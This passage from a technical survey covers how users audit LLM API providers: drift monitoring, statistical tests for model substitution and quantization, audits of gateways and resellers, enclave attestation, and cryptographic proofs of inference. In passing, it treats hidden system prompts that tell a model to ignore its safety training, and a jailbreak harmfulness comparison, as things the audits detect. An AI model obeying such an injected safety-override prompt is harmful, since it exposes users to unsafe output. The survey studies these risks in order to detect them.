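Neither method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs and does not accept a custom temperature. A tester can instead compare larger samples of ordinary text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which makes 800 requests for a few tokens each, typically every few hours. It converts the answers into vectors that represent their content and measures whether answers from different periods are further apart than answers from the same period. A permutation test like the one above then gives a p-value.

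In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a change of engine and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Leshin and colleagues limit false alarms by converting p-values into *e-values*, which a tester can multiply together over time. One standard conversion, e = 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 into about 0.7. If nothing has changed and each new test is valid given the earlier results, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row give 25, which would raise an alarm. Weaker evidence can also accumulate over many checks, as it probably did for the temperature change.

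### Harmless alarms and missed faults

A sensitive detector responds to any systematic difference, including harmless ones. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm on an endpoint hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a change, but it did not show that answers had become worse. If every check raises an alarm, testers can no longer use the alarms to identify important changes. In November, almost every check of the Kimi K2 model on another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none.

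Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an outside monitor must not mistake routine variation in the serving stack for a new model. But a detection threshold high enough to avoid this also hides small changes that matter.

Some serious faults barely change the response to a short probe. When the prompt is "x", a cache that discards tokens from long conversations has almost nothing to discard, and a classifier that reroutes biology questions is unlikely to flag the prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also note that a provider could shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop, without changing the first token.

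Rare faults are hard to detect even with suitable probes. At the initial rate of Claude's 2025 routing error, 24 independent probes would have had an 82% chance of all missing the affected servers.

Task benchmarks have a different limitation, because scores can hold steady while the model refuses fewer requests. Even a dedicated safety test can be too small to detect a change. If the model switches between refusing and complying on 0.5% of harmful requests after a change, a tester needs about 600 harmful requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one switch.

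### A two-stage scheme

Because of these weaknesses, a tester should use cheap probes to decide when to run expensive tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using log probability tracking in this way. A practical scheme has four steps:

1. Run a full task and safety evaluation, and collect a baseline of cheap probes during the same period.
2. Repeat the probes every hour or every day. Use logprobs if the API returns them, border inputs if it allows a low temperature, and sampled text otherwise.
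3. When an alarm sounds, send fresh probes to confirm it, and check the model field and the provider's notices for an explanation.
4. If the alarm persists, repeat the evaluation and compare it with the original question by question. It should include long conversations, tool use, harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them.

The tester should also repeat the full evaluation on a schedule, perhaps every three months, because some faults never affect the probes. Running all 2,900 tasks four times a year, plus once after an alarm, takes 14,500 task runs, whereas running them daily takes more than a million.

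The baseline should cover at least a week, including busy and quiet hours, to capture the endpoint's normal variation. An unusual baseline would distort every later comparison. The tester should keep the baseline from the last safety evaluation and replace it only after repeating that evaluation. Comparing each day only with the previous one can miss gradual change. If S moved by 0.1 a day in the same direction, no daily comparison would reach a threshold of 1.0, but the total shift after 30 days would be 3. A second comparison with recent results helps to date sudden changes.

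The tester should decide in advance how many false alarms are acceptable in a year across all endpoints. A daily test at the 1% level gives 3.65 false alarms a year on each endpoint. If a second test at the 1% level on fresh data must confirm each alarm, the rate falls to about one in 27 years per endpoint. A tester who monitors 100 endpoints would still get three or four confirmed false alarms a year. The tester can replace this two-test rule with accumulated e-values or a Page-Hinkley detector, but should first run the chosen method on an unchanged open-weight model under varying load to measure its actual false-alarm rate.

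**Accounts and regions.** In the earlier example of sticky routing, where one pool in ten is faulty, a tester needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty pool. Results from different accounts and regions should stay separate, because pooling them would dilute the shift to about a tenth of its size. Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm, so the significance threshold has to be stricter when more accounts are tested.

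Varying accounts also makes it harder for a provider to recognise the tests. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying network addresses, locations and patterns of use too. They also recommend dividing the probes into a public set, which others can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If only the private probes show a change, the provider may have adapted its system to the public ones. A provider that could identify every probe could still answer the probes from the old configuration and all other requests from a new one. Monitoring is therefore much better at detecting accidental or routine changes than changes a provider is determined to hide.

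## Checking a host against published weights

Monitoring compares an endpoint with its own past, so it cannot reveal that a host has served the wrong model from the first day. If the developer has published the weights, a user can run a *reference copy* and compare the host's answers with its answers. This comparison can expose *model substitution*, in which a host sells access to one model but answers with another, or with a cheaper version of the same model. It can also expose faults the host doesn't know about.

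The result depends on how the user runs the reference copy. A user who runs it at 16 bits with the newest chat template is testing whether the host does the same, but an honest host may use a different precision or template. Each method therefore has to allow for some differences, which can let a real substitution go undetected.

### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test. The user collects completions of the same prompts from the host and from the reference, with the same sampling settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Counting identical completions is no use, because even one model rarely writes the same long text twice. The test instead uses a *Hamming kernel* k, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token or character. It then estimates the *maximum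 mean discrepancy*,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are two reference completions of a prompt, z and z′ are two from the host, and E is an average. Suppose that two reference completions agree at 30% of positions on average, two host completions at 40%, and one of each at 28%. Dividing by length, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.56 = 0.14. If both served the same model, the three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. A permutation test shows how large a value chance would produce.

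In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten 50-token completions of each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. But most APIs return text instead of token IDs, and comparing characters is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character test always detected a 4-bit version and detected replacement with the 70B model 75% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

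In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock and two at Groq. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are more than two years old, so they don't show whether those companies' current endpoints match the published weights.

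The failures do not reveal a cause. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its completions also varied less than the reference's, which a lower temperature could explain. A pass is weak evidence about precision. Together AI disclosed that it quantized models, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the work before publication.)

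### One request per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is unlike ordinary use, and a host might notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer to each prompt, but much more local computation:

1. Send the host a prompt taken from real users' conversations, and generate 100 answers to it with the reference copy.
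2. Score every answer. For each token, take its rank in the reference model's ordering of possible next tokens, then average the logarithms of these ranks. An answer made entirely of top choices scores zero.
3. Calculate the share of reference answers that score below the host's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat with 100 prompts and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

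If the host serves the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land at any percentile. If its version picks unlikely tokens more often, too many answers land near the top. The test sorts the n shares from r₁ to rₙ and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²,

which measures how far they are from perfectly even spacing.

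Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every rate of substitution, from none of the requests to all of them. The rank-based test had an average power of 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three small models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the Hamming test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 against them.

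Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on live hosts. The rank-based test found a difference in 96% of trials for Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% for the same model on another type of local GPU. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, the rank-based test found a difference in 19% of trials, while the Hamming test found one in every trial because the API had dropped the space at the start of each answer, moving every character by one position. When they restored the space, the Hamming test's rate fell to 21%, so a tester who used only that test could have mistaken the missing space for a substituted model.

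### Detecting occasional substitution

A host may send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. The MMD is a squared distance between averages, so if a share q of answers comes from the substitute, the MMD falls to q² of its full value. At q = 0.2, it falls to 4%, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples for the same power. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) confirmed this problem on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of answers came from an 8-bit version, the power of Gao and colleagues' test dropped to about its false-alarm rate.

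*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. It uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a token. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the claimed model would produce at that point. For example, if a 25-token answer averages 0.7 more than expected per token, and each variance is 1, then z = 17.5/5 = 3.5.

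An honest host may use a higher temperature or a repetition penalty, which makes all its answers more surprising. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores add up to about zero, then counts the answers that score above 3. The tester sets the limit on that count by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and allowing for the worst of them. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, it writes about 20 of the 200 answers, and at least eight answers in the whole batch must score above 3 to exceed the limit.

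On 26 ordinary endpoints reached through OpenRouter, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the audit detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It used under $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes of GPU time. API-TAIL's developers also adapted the two older tests to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, but neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 short answers. They may not have adapted their rivals' methods in the best way, but the q² calculation suggests that the Hamming test would do badly in any case.

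The audit's results depend heavily on which configurations it treats as legitimate. Qwen's developer applies a penalty of about 1.5 to repeated tokens on its own endpoint. When the legitimate set left out such penalties, the audit wrongly flagged that endpoint 27% of the time. The set also includes models with lower-precision weights, so the audit is a poor test of precision. Endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights almost always passed on short answers.

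The audit almost never detected the older Qwen release when the developer's own platform served it. When another host served the same release, the audit caught 10% substitution 93% of the time with 400 long answers. Detection can therefore depend on both the substitute model and how the host serves it.

### Tokens as evidence

A model can answer a prompt in many valid ways, and tests on distributions have to accept all of them. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this freedom with DiFR, in which the host and the tester share the random seed. Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total,

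ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T the temperature and gᵢ a number drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The winners follow the model's usual probabilities. But anyone with the weights, the seed and the sampling code can recalculate the noise and predict each winner.

Suppose T is 1, tokens A and B have logits of 5.0 and 4.6, and their noise values are 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.7, so an honest host outputs B. If the host outputs A, the tester records a margin of 0.5. A tester without the seed would see nothing unusual about A, because it is the more likely token.

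Rounding changes which token scores highest only when the top scores are nearly tied. If a host runs the published weights, the margin between its token's score and the tester's top score is therefore zero for most tokens and usually small for the rest. The tester caps the largest margins, takes the average over many tokens, and compares it with results from trusted hardware. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the tester can process the whole answer in one prefill pass.

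The method separated 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an FP8 cache took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens because most tokens still matched. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test mostly failed to do.

Differences between honest systems limit this sensitivity. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary 16-bit inference with Hugging Face's library diverged from vLLM about as much as an FP8 cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face library out of their main baseline, but they acknowledge that each user has to decide whether to count such a difference as noise. The standard score also failed to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 for this model when the baseline combined two types of GPU, though it succeeded when the host and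 tester used the same hardware.

A user can check an open-weight host at temperature zero without a shared seed, because there is no sampling noise to reproduce. This tests only greedy answers. Checking ordinary traffic requires a host that accepts a seed and uses a known sampler. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding.

A more cooperative host can also send data from inside the model. In *Activation-DiFR*, the host takes an activation vector of 4,096 or more numbers, multiplies it by a random matrix that the tester also has, and sends the much shorter result. This projection roughly preserves distances, so the tester can compare it with the same projection of their own activations. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights.

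TOPLOC, an earlier method, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. The hardest comparison was detecting an FP8 cache when the two sides used different GPUs. In that test, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. On matching hardware, both needed less than one byte per token. Karvonen and colleagues also report that TOPLOC's original threshold, a single value for all models, does not detect quantization. These comparisons come from a rival team, though it trained the same kind of classifier on both methods' data.

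Activation data show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could generate an answer with a cheap model and then run that answer through the right one. The host would still have to pay for the right model's computation, so it would have little financial reason to do this.

### Where software checks fail

Cai and colleagues found that simpler checks could not reliably detect quantization. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a system prompt could change the answer. Benchmarks were little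 better, since quantization barely changed the scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its FP8 version 77.8%.

Requiring identical text would fail honest hosts too. Cai and colleagues compared various hosts' answers to 100 prompts at temperature zero with answers they generated locally, and never found an exact match. Logprobs were the most informative signal they tested, but these also varied with the inference engine and GPU type, and some hosts do not return them.

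They concluded that no software-only method can reliably catch a determined host. DiFR, which appeared seven months later, helps mainly when the host cooperates. As with monitoring, a host that recognises the probes can defeat the audit. Natural-looking prompts make the probes harder to recognise, but not impossible. Stronger assurance requires trusted hardware or cryptographic proof.

### What audits of gateways and resellers found

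Many customers reach models through a *gateway*, a service that forwards requests to several companies' models under one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Most of the models had no published weights, so the researchers used the developers' own APIs as the reference. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on features such as correctness, formatting and the number of reasoning steps. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's API. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of answers, and at three of them it recognised fewer than half.

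They also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference and later changed it. GPT-4o passed the final memory checks in all five runs through OpenAI's API, but in only one or two through one gateway. That gateway could have been using a weaker model or dropping part of the conversation. Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, while one charged 63% more.

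Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues treat a change in OpenAI's system fingerprint as a possible sign of a switch, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that the fingerprint also varies widely under a single model name on OpenAI's own API. A gateway's added instructions or settings might also change an answer's style enough to mislead a classifier. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested another text-based audit for this kind of error. The audit raised a flag 8% of the time after a small change in temperature and 61% of the time after a change between minimal and high reasoning effort, even though the model was the same.

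*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial resellers that offer models in regions where the developers do not. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers matched a different model better than the advertised one. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for example, best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

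In controlled tests, this matching method wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 11. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A seller would not save money that way, so a configuration mistake or a matching error is more plausible in those cases.

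The largest drop in accuracy came from endpoints that appeared to serve the correct model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The similar scores suggest a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish one. With one jailbreak method, the model's average harmfulness score was also lower through the resellers, at about 0.67 compared with 0.90 through Google. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would therefore have underestimated the risk of the official service.

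### Separating faults from deception

A host's outputs can differ from the reference model's for innocent reasons. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference's. SiliconFlow's resembled an FP8 model's, and FP8 is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

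Some developers check hosts themselves. Moonshot compared tool calls from other companies' deployments of its Kimi K2 model with those from a reference implementation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some deployments reached only 61% to 72% similarity. To call a tool, a model writes a request in a set format, which a parser in the serving software has to extract. A faulty parser can lose a valid call even when the weights are correct, so a low similarity score is not by itself evidence of a substitute model.

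Zhang and colleagues conclude from a difference in behaviour only that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one. They treat it as evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and they call the seller's claim deceptive if the seller offers that endpoint under the original model's name. Even then, they do not claim to know the seller's intent.

Before accusing a host, a tester can check the likely faults in turn:

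- **Chat template.** Send a very short prompt and compare the number of input tokens the host reports with the local count under each version of the template. A constant surplus suggests an added system prompt or marker.
- **Tool-call parser.** Ask for the raw text of a failed call, if the host can provide it. If the model wrote a valid call, the parser is at fault.
- **Precision.** Compare the host's greedy answers with local results at 16, 8 and 4 bits, after correcting the template. If the closest match is the precision the host advertises, it has kept its promise.

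### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the tester has.

| Available to the tester | Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Two-sample test or classifier, with the developer's API as reference | Finding a different model | Often misses 8-bit versions, and settings can cause false alarms |
| Text and weights | Rank-based test | Finding a consistent difference, such as 4-bit weights or a hidden prompt | Needs 100 local answers per prompt |
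| | API-TAIL | Finding occasional substitution | Tolerates lower precision by design |
| | DiFR at temperature zero | Checking templates and precision | Covers only greedy answers |
| Logprobs and weights | Direct comparison of logprobs on the same text | Finding lower precision | Needs a baseline for each engine and type of GPU |
| Weights and seed | DiFR | Checking both the model and the sampler | Needs a host with a known sampler |
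| Weights and activation data | Activation-DiFR or TOPLOC | Checking the model's computation from a few tokens | Does not check the sampler |

A user with the weights should usually start by comparing outputs at temperature zero, because this needs no help from the host and can expose a wrong template, the easiest fault to correct. Karvonen and colleagues used about 500,000 output tokens per host, which would cost at most a few dollars at typical prices. If the greedy answers match, the user can then run the rank-based test or API-TAIL on ordinary requests at the temperature people use.

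## Proving what was served with attestation and cryptography

When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can't check a provider's answers against a reference copy, so the provider has to supply evidence of which model it ran. It can run the model on hardware that signs a statement of the software it has loaded. It can also let others audit or rerun some of its answers, or publish mathematical proofs that a particular secret model produced them. These options differ greatly in cost and in whom the user has to trust.

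### How attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware also disables debugging features such as breakpoints, so an operator cannot use them to watch or alter the program.

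*Attestation* lets a user check which software an enclave has loaded. It relies on *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from data and that change if any part of the data changes. With H(x) for the hash of x, the process is as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The combined hash, m, is the *measurement*.
2. The enclave creates a private key, which never leaves its encrypted memory, and a matching public key, pk.
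3. The processor signs a report containing m and H(pk), using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The enclave answers a request and signs H(request) and H(answer) with its private key.
5. The user checks the chip's signature on the report, compares m with the value that an auditor has approved, and uses pk to check the signature on the answer.

If the provider loads different software, the measurement m no longer matches the approved value. If the provider answers from an ordinary server, it lacks the private key needed to sign the answer. The user should also include a fresh random number in each request so that the provider cannot resend an old signed answer.

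The weights need an extra step because a server usually loads them from disk after startup, when the processor has finished measuring. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in enclaves, solves this with a *hash tree*. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes together until a single root hash remains. A 16 GB model has about four million 4 KB blocks, but if the tree joins hashes in pairs, checking one block takes only about 22 further hashes on the path to the root. The Linux component dm-verity makes this check at every read, so the provider cannot start with the right weights and switch to others later.

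A chain of hashes connects the root hash of the weights to the signed measurement. The processor measures the firmware and the operating system's kernel. According to Tinfoil, the kernel's start-up command contains the hash of a configuration file, which in turn contains the root hash. A change to any of these items therefore changes the measurement or stops the server from loading the weights.

### What the measurement must include

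A hash of the weights alone would not reveal a new KV-cache format, because the engine creates the cache as it runs. An operator can switch the cache from 16 bits to 8 with one launch option. The attestation measurement has to include that option, the cache's scale factors and any eviction policy, as well as the engine, kernels, GPU driver and firmware.

A draft model has its own weights, so it needs its own root hash. The measurement must also include the acceptance rule, chat templates, system prompts and sampler defaults.

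Attestation often doesn't cover settings that arrive after the enclave has started. If the engine fetches its cache format setting from an outside server, the provider can change the format without changing the measurement. An attested server should either accept only settings that the measurement includes or record each later change in a signed log.

Even a complete measurement identifies only a program and its settings, and the program's behaviour can still vary. For example, a program could contain a rule to use an 8-bit cache whenever the server is busy. Its measurement would be the same at busy and quiet times, even though it used different number formats to produce its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis write that any change to the served configuration produces a different attestation report. This is true only if the report covers everything that can change, and someone has to read the code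 to check that it does.

An auditor who sees only a single combined hash also can't tell a security patch from a new cache format. A provider could instead sign a list with a separate hash for each component, so that the auditor could see which ones had changed. For secret components, the auditor would inspect the software privately and publish only the approved hashes.

### When a router sits outside the enclave

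Many services put a router in front of their servers. If the user's program encrypts each request so that only the enclave can decrypt it, a router outside the enclave can delay or drop the request but cannot read or alter it. The router can still choose which enclave receives the request. If a provider has one attested configuration with a 16-bit cache and another with an 8-bit cache, both produce genuine signatures, so the user has to check that the measurement behind every answer matches the approved one.

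A router that decrypts requests could forward 10% of them to an ordinary server. Those answers would lack a valid signature, but a user who checked only the first answer in a conversation would probably miss them. The router could also add a hidden instruction to a prompt, and the enclave would correctly sign its answer to the altered prompt. The signature covers H(request) so that the user can detect the change by comparing this hash with the hash of the request they sent.

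Routers that need to read the text, such as those that send biology questions to a different model, should also run in an enclave, with their classifiers and routing rules included in the measurement. Tinfoil runs both its routing server and its inference server in enclaves, and each presents its attestation evidence before the user sends any data.

### Attested services in 2026

Tinfoil attests model identity as well as privacy. It publishes its code and records the approved weights in a public log. It builds each package of weights from a fixed version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, so customers can tell which published weights a server has loaded.

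The largest companies have built attested services mainly for privacy. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in the cloud for features that handle personal data. InfoQ (2025) reports that it uses AMD-based enclaves. Google describes a hardened platform for its own TPU chips with properties "comparable to a typical TEE", in which trusted machines attest to one another before they exchange data. eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* presents Google's service as a competitor to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which also aims to protect users' data.

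This kind of attestation can assure users that their data stays on approved machines. To learn which Gemini configuration produced a response, a user would also need a published measurement for that configuration and a way to compare it with the server's. Google's TPUs present a further difficulty because Google makes the chip, writes the software and provides the service. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect users from a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

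Enclaves can also protect secret weights on someone else's machines. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which a proprietary model stays locked until the enclave passes attestation. The model's owner can then trust that the machine is safe, but users learn nothing from the check unless they can also see the attestation report.

The slowdown from running a model in an enclave depends on the workload. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with enclave support. Throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% on the same type of GPU.

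Overhead was higher in a test closer to an auditor's needs. Tinfoil (2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight H200 GPUs. It attached tools that let an auditor examine the model's internal activity, and measured an overhead of 33% to 38%. In such a setup, the auditor can check that the weights are the right ones while the owner keeps them secret, and can later prove which tests were run without publishing the tests.

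### IMMACULATE: random audits of the logits

IMMACULATE, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, needs no special GPU. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model. While serving, it records the logits behind each choice of token or expert and sends a hash of this record with every answer. The record takes up about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open-weight models. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and reveals the audit only after receiving the answer.

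The provider must then replay that answer on the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices of token and expert, so that one early difference does not derail the comparison. It proves how far the recorded logits are from the replayed ones, without revealing the model. One measure of this distance is the *total variation*,

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two sets of logits give to token i. If the served model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and the reference gives 0.58 and 0.42, the distance is 0.12.

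The audit flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a set distance. Rounding alone rarely produces a large distance. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps with the claimed 16-bit version, 1.7% with an FP8 version and 11% when the 8B model was substituted. In a 500-step answer, those rates average about 0.09, 8.5 and 55 steps.

The threshold has to be strict so that honest answers almost never fail. With an estimated false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, the audit flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of FP8 answers from the four models tested, and at least 42% of answers from a substituted model. Such low rates are enough if the auditor makes many requests. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit catches 1% of the altered answers, the chance of a flag is 0.1% per audit, and

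ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

audits give a 95% chance of at least one. Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day and tolerate three flags. A provider that cheated at this rate would exceed three on about 35% of days, and would have only a 5% chance of getting through a week. An honest provider would fail less than once in ten million days.

These results depend on a false-alarm rate that Guo and colleagues extrapolated from the tail of the distribution, because they tested only thousands of requests. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, an honest provider would fail as often as this cheating one. Guo and colleagues also assume that a provider cheats to save money and therefore does so on at least 10% of requests. A change that affects safety may alter far fewer answers. If it altered 0.1% of them and the audit again caught 1% of those, it would flag an extra 1 in 100,000 answers,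 no more than the limit for false alarms.

The audits reduce normal service throughput by only 0.3% to 1.0%, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer. At 900 times, a day's 3,000 proofs take as long as 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is 0.27% of the work of a service that answers a billion requests a day, but 27% for one that answers ten million. The prototype produces its "proof" by running the reference model inside an Intel CPU enclave, so it doesn't need trusted GPUs, but the auditor still has to trust Intel's hardware. Guo and colleagues' design also permits a purely cryptographic proof, which would take much more computation.

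### EigenAI: rerunning the same computation

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) makes the model's answer exactly repeatable, so checking it requires only a rerun. Each request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver, decoding rule and random seed. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt containing their hashes. Anyone can challenge the result within a fixed period.

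After a challenge, EigenAI selects a committee of verifiers, who have all put down deposits. Each verifier reruns the request inside an enclave and compares the result with the operator's, byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm a match, the operator loses its deposit. If π is the probability of a challenge, G the gain from cheating and S the deposit, the operator's expected gain is

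(1 − π)G − πS.

This is negative when π exceeds G/(G + S). For example, a deposit of $99,000 makes a $1,000 fraud unprofitable if the chance of a challenge is more than 1%.

The deterministic kernels gave identical results in all 10,000 test runs on H100 GPUs, including runs on two separate machines. Results from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Faulty memory also caused outputs to vary until Alves and colleagues required error correction.

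Determinism added about 1.8% to latency in EigenAI's test, far less than the slowdown that Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang's batch-invariant mode. But the two results have different baselines. EigenAI uses llama.cpp and compared its own kernels with NVIDIA's standard ones for batches of eight requests, so its result does not show that a large provider could make its fastest engine deterministic with as little slowdown.

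EigenAI is also hard to use with secret weights, because the verifiers have to run the model. The owner would have to send its weights to their enclaves and trust the hardware to protect them. User privacy is also incomplete. The operator has to process the user's text to answer, so it can read the request unless it also works inside an enclave, even though Alves and colleagues say that it never sees the text.

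### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a code that hides them but prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then proves that the committed weights turn a particular request into a particular answer.

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider says that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector r and test whether

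C r = A(B r),

which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems apply checks of this kind to values that remain hidden.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because the prover has to encode and commit to the intermediate results. Among the earlier systems Song lists, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU for Llama 2 13B. FlashProve, from 2026, handles a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but needs roughly 70 to 90 times as much GPU time as ordinary prefill.

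These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the provider serves, because they replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which are easier to handle in a proof. In SLP, another system that Song describes, the whole-number version of the model agreed with a 32-bit version on only about 85% of greedy token choices. An honest provider might therefore be unable to prove an answer it really served. Such failures would also leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden activations.

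### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next in November 2026 to prove facts about the floating-point calculation that actually ran. The provider commits once to its deployed weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and the largest rounding error each operation may have. It then serves requests as usual while recording each operation's inputs and outputs.

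After an answer is complete, the provider commits to a record of the inputs and outputs of the model's operations. A hash of the commitment and the answer determines which operations the provider has to prove. For each one, it proves that the recorded output is close enough to the correct result for the recorded input. Because every check starts from recorded values, rounding errors do not build up from one layer to the next. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary processor.

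If a share s of the computation is wrong, weighted by cost, k random samples catch at least one wrong operation with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

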